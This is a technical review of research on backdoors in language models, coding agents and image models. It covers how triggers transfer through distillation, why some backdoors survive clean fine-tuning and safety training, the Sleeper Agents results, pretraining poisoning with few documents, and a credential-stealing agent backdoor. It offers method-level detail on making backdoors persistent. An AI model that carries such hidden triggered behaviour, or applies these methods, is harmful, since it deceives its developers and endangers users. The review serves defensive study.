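De Muri and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers choose rare words so that the backdoor does not activate in ordinary use. But if a word hardly ever appears in the distillation prompts, the teacher's outputs hardly ever include its response to that word, so the student can't learn that response. The earlier trigger words appeared in about 1% or fewer of Alpaca's instructions.

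A common word would give the student plenty of examples, but it would also set off the backdoor constantly, and the user would see harmful answers in the distillation data. T-MTB's compromise is a trigger made of several words that are common separately and rare together. Suppose each of three words appears in 10% of prompts, independently of the others. The share of prompts with at least one of them is

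$$1-(1-0.1)^3=27.1\%$$

while the share with all three is $0.1^3=0.1\%$. In 50,000 prompts, about 13,550 would contain part of the trigger and only 50 would contain all of it.

This helps only if part of the trigger affects the teacher. De Muri and colleagues argue that one word of the trigger slightly raises the probability of the target behaviour without changing what the teacher writes. The student matches those probabilities and so learns to associate the word with the behaviour.

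To test this, they removed every prompt containing any of the trigger words, then gradually put those prompts back. The student's ASR rose as they did so, mostly because of prompts with exactly one of the words. Adding prompts also made the dataset larger, so some of the increase may be due to more training.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on a teacher's text with students trained to match its logits. The backdoor made the teacher refuse any request that contained the trigger. Students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained on logits refused 20.5% on average, and the highest rate was 85.5%, for a student with a T-MTB-style trigger.

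Their results also complicate the explanation based on rarity. The same 4-billion-parameter Gemma student refused 41.5%, 44.0% and 46.0% of requests with three other triggers (an invented word and two random numbers). So common words helped but were not necessary for substantial transfer. The studies used different models and target behaviours, and a refusal may be easier to pass on than a harmful answer. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once.

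The measured ASR also depended on how success was defined. The teacher had learned to refuse with one exact sentence, which no student ever reproduced. Counting only that sentence would have given every student an ASR of 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests in different words.

### Planning for more datasets

An attacker doesn't know which data a user will distil on. De Muri and colleagues therefore chose trigger words from Alpaca alone, then added ShareGPT (real conversations with chatbots), CodeAlpaca (programming) and a set of maths problems. They tested two target behaviours, answering harmful requests and replying in French. Each cell below gives the student's ASR for harmful answers, then for French.

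| Datasets the attacker planned for | Student trained on Alpaca | Student trained on ShareGPT | Student trained on CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% / 62.8% | 7.8% / 13.4% | 8.9% / 50.2% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% / 55.7% | 37.7% / 49.2% | 11.8% / 59.4% |
| The above and CodeAlpaca | 16.9% / 31.1% | 59.9% / 67.9% | 36.9% / 64.0% |
| The above and maths | 14.4% / 12.9% | 47.2% / 62.1% | 20.2% / 22.4% |

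The drawback of covering more datasets is clearest for the French backdoor. Its ASR on Alpaca fell with every added dataset, from 62.8% to 12.9%, probably because each addition brought in trigger words that are rarer in Alpaca, which left the student with less to learn from.

The trade-off varies. Adding CodeAlpaca raised both ASRs for students trained on ShareGPT, possibly because one of the chosen words is common in both datasets. Planning for a dataset does not guarantee success on it, since students trained on maths answered in French only 0.8% of the time even when the attacker had planned for maths. The harmful-answer results for maths are hard to interpret, because students of a clean teacher also answered 20% of harmful requests after training on maths.

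Using more than one dataset also reduced stealth somewhat. The French teacher's FTR rose from 4.4% with one dataset to 12.3% with two, but was only 5.9% with all four.

### What the attacker must know

T-MTB does not require the exact dataset used for distillation. When triggers were chosen from Alpaca alone, students trained on programming data still responded in French to half of the triggered prompts. But triggers chosen from maths problems transferred poorly to other subjects, so the attacker needs some overlap in vocabulary. The attack also requires full control over the teacher's training and a user who distils from logits. De Muri and colleagues did not test an attacker who can poison only a small part of the teacher's data.

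The user's training settings are harder to predict. With the trigger and dataset fixed, the ASR for harmful answers ranged from 11.0% to 78.9% across these settings, although De Muri and colleagues describe the attack as robust to them. The settings that produced the highest ASR also cut the student's score on a test of general knowledge from about 0.60 to 0.38.

The choice of student also matters. When a Qwen model taught a smaller Qwen model, the student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also 45.3% without it. A Mistral model taught by Llama 2 answered 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so distillation had weakened its safety training but passed on no measurable backdoor. The French backdoor did transfer from Llama 2 to Mistral, with an ASR of 68.6% and an FTR of 3.3%.

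A backdoor can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. *BAPLe++* (2026) studied backdoors in learned prompts, which are small sets of numbers that adapt a medical image model to a task. Hospitals might share these prompts. Those made for MedCLIP kept nearly all their effect on another model, BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP.

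## Why further training weakens some backdoors and spares others

Clean fine-tuning data contains no triggered inputs, so no example directly penalises the attacker's output. Backdoors weaken anyway because they share weights with the ordinary task, so updates for that task can disturb them. The damage varies widely. In the *TrojanZoo* tests, full tuning more than halved BadNets' attack success rate (ASR) but hardly weakened the latent backdoor. The mathematics of a single training step partly explains the difference.

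### One step of clean training

Write $L_b$ for the backdoor loss, $L_c$ for the clean loss, and $g_b$ and $g_c$ for their gradients at the released weights $\theta$. One step of clean training moves the weights to

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_c$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Taylor's theorem approximates the backdoor loss near $\theta$ from its slope and curvature. For a small change $d$ in the weights,

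$$L_b(\theta+d)\approx L_b(\theta)+g_b\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_b\,d$$

Substituting $d=-\eta g_c$ gives the change in the backdoor loss:

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_c^{\top}H_b\,g_c$$

The inner product $g_b\cdot g_c$ equals $\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine measures gradient alignment, and when it is positive, the alignment term, $-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$, is negative, so a step that helps the ordinary task also tends to help the backdoor.

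The other term depends on curvature. The Hessian $H_b$ is a matrix of the rates at which each component of $g_b$ changes with each weight. The $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so $g_c^{\top}H_b\,g_c$ is a single number, equal to the curvature of the backdoor loss along the clean step times the squared length of $g_c$. Around a well-trained backdoor the loss mostly curves upwards, so this term usually raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor.

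Suppose both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature along the step is 4. The curvature term is then $0.01/2\times4=0.02$ for any cosine between the gradients.

| Cosine | Alignment term | Curvature term | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

A positive cosine is therefore not enough to protect a backdoor. The learning rate matters too, because the alignment term grows with $\eta$ and the curvature term with $\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.5, even a cosine of 0.6 gives a change of $-0.3+0.5=+0.2$.

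Backdoor loss can rise before ASR falls. Suppose a model chooses between two outputs and gives the attacker's output a probability $p$. The log-odds of that output, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are about 2.2 when $p$ is 90% and 9.2 when $p$ is 99.99%. If every training step on clean data reduced the log-odds by 0.1, a backdoor that started at 90% would stop working after about 22 steps, and one that started at 99.99% after about 92. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that backdoors with a lower initial loss survived fine-tuning better.

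### Why one step does not settle thousands

Fine-tuning often takes thousands of steps, and the total change in the backdoor loss is the sum of the changes at each step. Each step starts from new weights and usually uses a new batch of data, so the gradients, the cosine and the curvature all change. A backdoor with a cosine of 0.6 at release could have a negative cosine a hundred steps later. Zhan and colleagues, who use the alignment term in their analysis, acknowledge that it does not predict the full course of training.

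*BadGCL* (2026) treats the whole path, for networks that learn a series of tasks from graphs (data about items and the links between them). It considers the gap between the two losses, here using the clean loss on the first task:

$$\Phi(\theta)=L_b(\theta)-L_c(\theta)$$

The gradient of this gap is $g_b-g_c$, which the paper calls the gradient mismatch. If the mismatch stays small along the whole training path, the gap changes slowly, so keeping the clean loss low also keeps the backdoor loss low.

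This is a much stronger condition than a positive cosine at the start. For gradients of length 1, the mismatch has length $\sqrt{2-2\cos\varphi}$, which is 1.26 at a cosine of 0.2, 0.89 at 0.6 and 0.14 at 0.99. A cosine that is high by the standards of this literature may therefore be a poor predictor of where a long training run will end.

### Keeping the backdoor out of the way

An attacker can try to minimize the interaction between the two tasks. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) does this in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model. In each round, a few devices train on their own data and send their weight changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can plant a backdoor, but updates from the other devices usually erase it soon after the attacker stops taking part.

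A small number of weights account for most of the length of the honest devices' combined gradient. Neurotoxin restricts the attacker's changes to the other weights, where later honest updates are less likely to overwrite those changes. This resembles the toy problem in which each loss has its own weight.

The separation is only partial in a real network. Neurotoxin restricts which weights the attacker changes, but a triggered input still passes through the whole network, so the backdoor's output also depends on weights that honest devices keep updating. The inner product $g_b\cdot g_c$ can therefore be nonzero.

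Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its ASR stayed above 50% after the attacker left. In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit comments, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 67. They call this five times longer, although the ratio is about six. They report that Neurotoxin made lifespans two to five times longer in most cases across their ten tasks.

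Neurotoxin's advantage over the ordinary backdoor was largest for triggers that are common in everyday text. With a three-word trigger, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan was 78 rounds and Neurotoxin's was 123. With a single common word, the lifespans were 32 and 122 rounds. Honest devices probably update the weights involved in common words more often, so an attacker gains more by avoiding those weights.

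Neurotoxin also reduced the curvature of the backdoor loss in the two tasks for which Zhang and colleagues report curvature. Lower curvature shrinks the second term of the expansion above, so some of the backdoor's longer lifespan may come from a flatter loss rather than from avoiding heavily updated weights.

Avoiding too many weights made the backdoor harder to learn and shortened its lifespan again. Neurotoxin was also more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary backdoor. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41, which was still about three times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updates from honest participants already disturb the ordinary backdoor, so a little more disturbance affects it less.

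Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, found that the rule does not hold throughout an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time. Avoiding frequently updated weights made the backdoor last longer in the layer that processes each new word, but fade sooner in the layer that carries information forward from earlier words. How often honest training changes a weight is evidently only part of what determines whether a backdoor stored there will last.

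### Making clean training help the backdoor

P-Trojan takes nearly the opposite approach. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, from December 2025, describes how the attacker chooses a trigger $\tau$ for which the two gradients point in similar directions:

$$\max_{\tau}\ \frac{G_b\cdot G_c}{\|G_b\|\,\|G_c\|}$$

Here $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses with respect to the model's final-layer embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token just before the model produces its output. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the model in the usual way. If the gradients stay aligned, the user's clean training should reinforce the backdoor.

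The experiments used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made them refuse to judge whether a film review was positive. For the smallest model, an ordinary trigger had a cosine of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on film reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

These two results do not fully fit the theory. The paper attributes the ordinary trigger's decline to clean updates that conflict with the backdoor, but a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so the alignment term would lower the backdoor loss. The decline must have some other cause, such as curvature, gradients that changed during training, or a difference between gradients at the embeddings and at the weights.

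Comparing two triggers also can't separate the effect of alignment from that of their other differences. A third trigger, optimised to lower the backdoor loss rather than to align the gradients, gives a better comparison. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after clean fine-tuning on film reviews.

| Model | Ordinary trigger | Trigger optimised for backdoor loss | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
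| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% |

In the largest model, both optimised triggers started with an ASR of 100%, but only P-Trojan's survived further training. This suggests that alignment helps a backdoor persist in a way that optimising the trigger for success alone does not. But backdoors with an ASR of 100% can still differ greatly in backdoor loss, so P-Trojan's may simply have been stronger at release.

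### The importance of old data

P-Trojan's alignment is with one task, here judging film reviews, but a user might train the model on something unrelated. The next table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model after the user cleaned it with film reviews and then trained it on maths and programming.

| Training on maths and programming | ASR | Film-review accuracy | Maths accuracy | Programming accuracy |
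|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with some clean film reviews | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| Some weights frozen, no film reviews | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

Developers use replay, which mixes in data from an earlier task, to stop a model from forgetting what it has learned. The paper describes replay as restoring the backdoor, but the rows come from separate training runs, so replay prevented a loss rather than reversing one.

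The expansion offers a simple explanation. Without replay, $g_c$ comes entirely from maths and programming, and P-Trojan did not align the backdoor with those tasks. Replay adds the film-review gradient, which is aligned with the backdoor. Freezing prevents forgetting by keeping weights fixed, so the last row is not evidence for alignment.

The paper's headline result is persistence of over 99%, but the cross-task results behind it for the two larger models include replay. A user who trained only on new data would have seen persistence of 67%. That is still a serious backdoor, but P-Trojan depends more on the user's choices than the headline result suggests.

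A user who replays old data to preserve a skill can therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to it. Neurotoxin instead depends on later training continuing to make little change to the weights that hold its backdoor. A new task that relies heavily on those weights could plausibly erase the backdoor, whether or not the user replays old data.

### Testing P-Trojan's bound

The paper supports the method with an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. If $\delta$ is the change in the weights and its length is at most $\Delta$, then

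$$L_b(\theta+\delta)\le L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi_E$$

The constant $\beta$ bounds the curvature, $G$ bounds the length of the embedding gradients, and $\varphi_E$ is the angle between those gradients. The positive constant $\upsilon$ converts gradients at the embeddings into gradients at the weights. Like the one-step expansion, the formula has an alignment term that helps the backdoor and a curvature term that hurts it.

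The conversion by a single constant is a weak point. Fine-tuning changes weights, so the alignment that matters is between the weight gradients. Suppose a model has two embedding values, with $G_b=(2,1)$ and $G_c=(2,-1)$. Their inner product is $4-1=3$ and each has length $\sqrt5$, so the cosine is $3/5=0.6$, the same as P-Trojan's. Now suppose that changing the weights moves the second value three times as strongly as the first. The weight gradients are then $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, and their cosine is

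$$\frac{4-9}{13}\approx-0.38$$

Training on the clean task would now tend to damage the backdoor, even though the embedding gradients were well aligned. In a real network, the relation between weights and embeddings also varies between inputs, so a trigger can change that relation.

The bound also assumes that fine-tuning does not raise the clean loss on the original task, but the proof covers only a single plain gradient step along $-g_c$. Many other weight changes would not raise the clean loss either. If the weight gradients $g_b$ and $g_c$ each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, $g_b$ has a component of length 0.8 at right angles to $g_c$. To first order, a step of length 0.1 along that component leaves the clean loss unchanged and raises the backdoor loss by 0.08.

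Training on a new task can easily violate even the weaker assumption. In the run without replay, accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.30% after the earlier clean-up stage to 80.83%, so the clean loss had probably risen. The bound does not cover that run, which was the run where the ASR fell.

Finally, the bound is useful only for small updates, because the curvature term grows with $\Delta^2$ and the alignment term only with $\Delta$. With $\beta=4$, $\upsilon G=1$ and a cosine of 0.6, it rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only if $\Delta$ is at most 0.3. At $\Delta=1$ it allows the loss to rise by 1.4. Even with perfectly aligned gradients, it allows a rise of 1 at $\Delta=1$, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that perfect alignment would prevent any rise.

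The proof therefore does not explain the measured ASRs or guarantee that clean training will fail, but this is no reason to doubt the measurements.

Zhan and colleagues later tested P-Trojan on a 7-billion-parameter coding agent. P-Trojan kept an ASR of 52% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. The test used only 100 triggered inputs, so some of the 12-point difference could be due to chance. The advantage was also far smaller than in the original experiments, which used smaller models and simpler tasks.

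### Alignment measured at the weights

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor attack on CLIP and similar models, avoids some of these problems. It gathers the representations of triggered images into a tight cluster near those of real images of the target class, an idea it shares with the latent backdoor. It is also designed to keep the model's parameters in a region where the loss curves gently.

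Their argument for alignment is geometric. Let $u$ be the vector from the average representation of other images to that of the target class, and let $m$ be its length. In a simplified model, clean training strengthens recognition of the target class along $u$. If triggered images lie at an offset $v$ from the target class, the backdoor needs the direction $u+v$. When $v$ is no longer than $\varepsilon$,

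$$u\cdot(u+v)=m^2+u\cdot v\ \ge\ m(m-\varepsilon)$$

The two directions therefore agree if the triggered images are closer to the target class than the target class is to other images. To extend this result to the weights, Liang and colleagues require $m>K\varepsilon$, where $K$ measures how unevenly changes in the weights affect the representation. In the example with two embedding values, $K$ is $3^2=9$, so the triggered images would have to be nine times closer. This condition accounts for the conversion that P-Trojan's proof treats as a constant, but it could be very hard to meet in a large network.

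Their bound on forgetting also uses weight gradients. For one clean step,

$$\Delta L_b\le-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\eta^2\|g_c\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. This is the one-step expansion with its curvature replaced by a worst case. It is more careful than P-Trojan's bound, but it covers a single small step within a limited region, so it leaves the problem of thousands of steps unsolved.

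Liang and colleagues also measured the cosines directly, for their attack and for its predecessor, BadCLIP.

| Attack | Average cosine | Batches with a positive cosine | ASR at release | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | −0.0014 | 42% | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| BadCLIP++ | 0.0349 | 75% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The cosine for BadCLIP++ was positive on average, as the theory predicts, but it was very small, and it was negative in a quarter of batches. BadCLIP had almost no alignment and still lost only about six points, so strong alignment is evidently not necessary for a backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

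The difference was far greater under CleanerCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on varied combinations of clean data. BadCLIP's ASR fell to 1.61%, while that of BadCLIP++ was still 96.32%. BadCLIP++ had a more compact cluster of triggered images, slightly better alignment, and about half the maximum curvature ($1.60\times10^5$ compared with $3.27\times10^5$). We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences made it more durable.

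These measurements also allow a rough check of the bound. If the two gradients have the same length, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only when

$$\eta\le\frac{2\cos\varphi}{\kappa}=\frac{2\times0.0349}{1.60\times10^5}\approx4.4\times10^{-7}$$

The clean fine-tuning in the experiments used a learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, about ten times larger than the guarantee's limit. The comparison is rough because the optimiser rescaled each weight's update and the curvature along the actual steps may have been far below the maximum. Still, the backdoor seems to have survived under conditions the guarantee does not cover.

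### Strength and alignment together

Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing alignment on its own. Their measure, which they call compatibility, is

$$C=\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|}$$

The compatibility measure uses weight gradients and is positive when a small training step on clean data would help the backdoor. The experiment compared variants of similar strength, chosen from many made from one backdoored model. Attack success rate after fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, though not steadily. Because the variants still differed slightly in strength, the results support but don't prove that alignment has a separate effect.

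The original backdoors had negative compatibility in all three models, which fits the steep falls in attack success rate (ASR) that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The backdoors modified to persist had positive compatibility and greater strength (the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss).

| Model size (parameters) | Compatibility, before → after | Strength, before → after | ASR after clean fine-tuning, before → after |
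|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 → +0.001 | 9.5 → 11.5 | 8% → 21% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 → +0.016 | 10.9 → 14.3 | 20% → 74% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 → +0.024 | 10.0 → 16.1 | 7% → 37% |

Within each model, strength, compatibility and the backdoor's survival through further training rose together, but this pattern did not hold across models. The modified 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength and compatibility, yet its backdoor survived only half as well as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. A defender could not have predicted which model's backdoor would survive better by measuring strength and compatibility at release.

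Alignment without strength did little to preserve the backdoor. The variant that Zhan and colleagues trained without the strength term kept an ASR of only 5%, even though its compatibility was still +0.006.

### Earlier ideas: choosing layers and changing the architecture

RIPPLe, a 2020 attack on pretrained language models, used gradient alignment before P-Trojan did, penalising unfavourable inner products between the two gradients. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found that RIPPLe failed when the user fine-tuned with a higher learning rate than the attacker had used. This is to be expected from the expansion, because the curvature term grows faster with the learning rate than the alignment term does.

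Li, Song and colleagues instead relied on differences between layers. Fine-tuning BERT changed the later layers substantially and the early layers much less, while earlier attacks had made most of their changes in the later layers. The new method trained every layer, including the first few, to respond to the trigger. Like Neurotoxin, it put the backdoor where later training was less likely to disturb it, but it targeted whole layers rather than individual weights.

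The attack success rate is how often the trigger makes a fine-tuned model give the attacker's label to texts from another class. On short film reviews, the rate was 56.5% for the new method, 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for BadNets. A clean model mislabelled 8.9% of the reviews in this way, so fine-tuning had nearly removed the two older attacks. The new method's advantage was much smaller when the attacker prepared the backdoor on short reviews and the user fine-tuned on long ones, with rates of 15.0%, 11.5% and 11.0% respectively. In one test on spam, the new method reached 81.2%, slightly below both older attacks.

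All of these backdoors reside in weights, which further training can change. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, a backdoor hidden in the structure of an image classifier using fixed operations that have no trainable weights. It survived even when the user discarded every weight and retrained the network from scratch. The one-step expansion does not apply to these operations, because a training step changes only the weights around them. To remove the backdoor, the user would have to inspect the architecture or replace it.

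## Survival through the training of language models and agents

Most of the tests above used one round of clean fine-tuning on a narrow task, but developers train chat models and agents in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions or use tools, and later stages reward the answers and actions that the developer prefers. A backdoor that enters through web text has to survive every stage after pretraining, while one in a supplied model only has to survive whatever training the recipient adds.

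### Sleeper agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave a later year. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Supervised fine-tuning for safety, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably.

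Adversarial training uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour and teaches the model to respond well to them. In some settings, it made backdoored models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. A developer who tested such a model only on those similar prompts would have seen an improvement even though the backdoor still worked.

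Reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of triggered vulnerabilities in one configuration. Zhan and colleagues note that the original paper offered random noise and the model's improved ability as explanations.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on a large amount of malicious data, which is the main limitation of their experiments. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. The experiments by Hubinger and colleagues are good evidence that safety training can fail to remove an established backdoor, but they don't show how easily an outsider could establish one.

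### Poisoning the pretraining text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore planted their backdoors during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

They tested three backdoors in separate models. The first made the model produce gibberish, the second made it repeat the private contents of its prompt, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. (A fourth attack biased the model's answers about certain products and facts for every user, so it had no trigger and was not a backdoor.)

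The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after both stages of clean training, and still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The second backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models. The third did not measurably survive. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but did not consistently make them less safe than clean models.

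Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer. Another possible reason is that the safety training taught the models to give safe answers to many harmful requests, the inputs on which this backdoor depended, but did not target gibberish.

An attack counted as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a reasonable test of whether clean training removes every trace of an attack, but an attack could pass it and still be too weak to use in practice.

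### The number of poisoned documents

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to a billion tokens for every trillion in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

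About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter chat model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

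These experiments mainly measure how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, because the clean examples were mixed in with the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues separately tested the effect of later clean training on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They planted the backdoor using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and each reached an ASR of nearly 100%. Clean training then slowly weakened all three, at different rates. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

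That crossover makes it hard to rank backdoors by a single measure of durability, since the ranking can depend on how long the later training lasts. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training of a chat model, and they called the earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

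### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tracked their credential-stealing backdoor through two stages of a coding agent's training. In the first, a developer fine-tunes the supplied model on 5,000 records of successful work on software problems. In the second, reinforcement learning gives the agent full reward for solving a problem and partial reward for producing a change that resembles the correct one.

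The table shows the ASR after each stage. The attacker trained the "prepared" backdoors further before release to increase the two factors discussed above, strength and gradient compatibility. "First position" means that the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work.

| Model and backdoor | Random position, after fine-tuning | Random position, after reinforcement learning | First position, after fine-tuning | First position, after reinforcement learning |
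|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, prepared | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7 billion, prepared | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 30 billion, prepared | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

With the trigger at a random position, all three ordinary backdoors had an ASR of 100% at release, so fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss. Reinforcement learning changed the random-position figures by at most two points. At every point checked during reinforcement learning, none of the agents sent credentials on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

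A likely reason reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor is that it could only penalise what the agent did. If the trigger never appeared in the training tasks, the agent would not have sent the credentials, so it could not have lost reward for doing so. But supervised fine-tuning did not penalise the behaviour directly either, and it still greatly weakened the backdoor.

Fine-tuning also involved more training. It lasted 3,000 updates, while reinforcement learning lasted 150 steps at a peak learning rate a hundred times lower. The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning mainly because the weights changed much less, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently less damaging to backdoors than supervised fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement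 learning improved agents' performance on ordinary tasks and left ASR essentially unchanged.

### How much 100 inputs can show

Each figure in the table comes from 100 triggered inputs, with one response to each. For a measured rate of 20%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}}=0.04$$

or four percentage points. The rate over a larger set of similar inputs could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The fall from 100% to 20% is far too large to be an accident of which inputs the researchers chose. The rises during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, are not. Training the same model again could also give a different result, and the uncertainty from that doesn't appear in the standard error at all.

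Zhan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can amplify a backdoor. Their best evidence, reported in an appendix, comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the ASR of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter backdoor in the first position rose from 51% to 70%. A rise this large is harder to attribute to the choice of inputs, but the paper does not establish what caused it or whether it is reproducible.

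### The effect of context

After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20% with the trigger in one position and 2% with it in the other. The trigger was the same in both, so the surrounding context must explain the difference. When the trigger comes first, the agent has done little or no work yet. The attacker had planted the backdoor with triggers at random points, which probably gave the model more practice at responding in the middle of a task.

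But this explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the earlier version of the experiment, the same comparison had the opposite result, with 40% at a random position and 51% in the first position. For the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter agent, position hardly mattered after fine-tuning. Context can determine whether a surviving backdoor works, but these results don't show which contexts are safer.

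In the main version of the experiment, the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test inputs all came from different software problems, while the earlier version allowed some overlap. The ordinary backdoors survived fine-tuning much better in the earlier version, with random-position ASRs of 49% instead of 8% for the 3-billion-parameter agent and 40% instead of 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

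Repeated records can't explain much of this, since the data used to plant the backdoor and the developer's training data shared only two complete records. Different records from the same software problems may have mattered more, or results may vary a lot between training runs. In either case, a survival rate measured when the attacker and developer use similar data may overestimate survival when the attacker has to guess what data the developer will use.

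### More training and different data

Zhan and colleagues also continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter agent. Another 3,100 updates on the same records reduced its ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then tried two continuations from near the end of that run. The first reused the same records, and the ASR was still 16% after 800 updates. The second used records the model had not been trained on, and the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

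This resembles the earlier finding on Amazon reviews, where new examples weakened a backdoor more than repeated passes through old ones. The comparison is imperfect because the second continuation ran almost four times as long and used records of failed attempts at software problems. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the agent could still do its ordinary work afterwards. Still, the 20% that remained after the main fine-tuning was evidently not permanent.

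### Weak agents

Zhan and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real software projects, and the agents solved few of them. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none before it received the backdoor and 9% after all the training, with either kind of backdoor. The 3-billion-parameter agents solved about 7% by the end of training.

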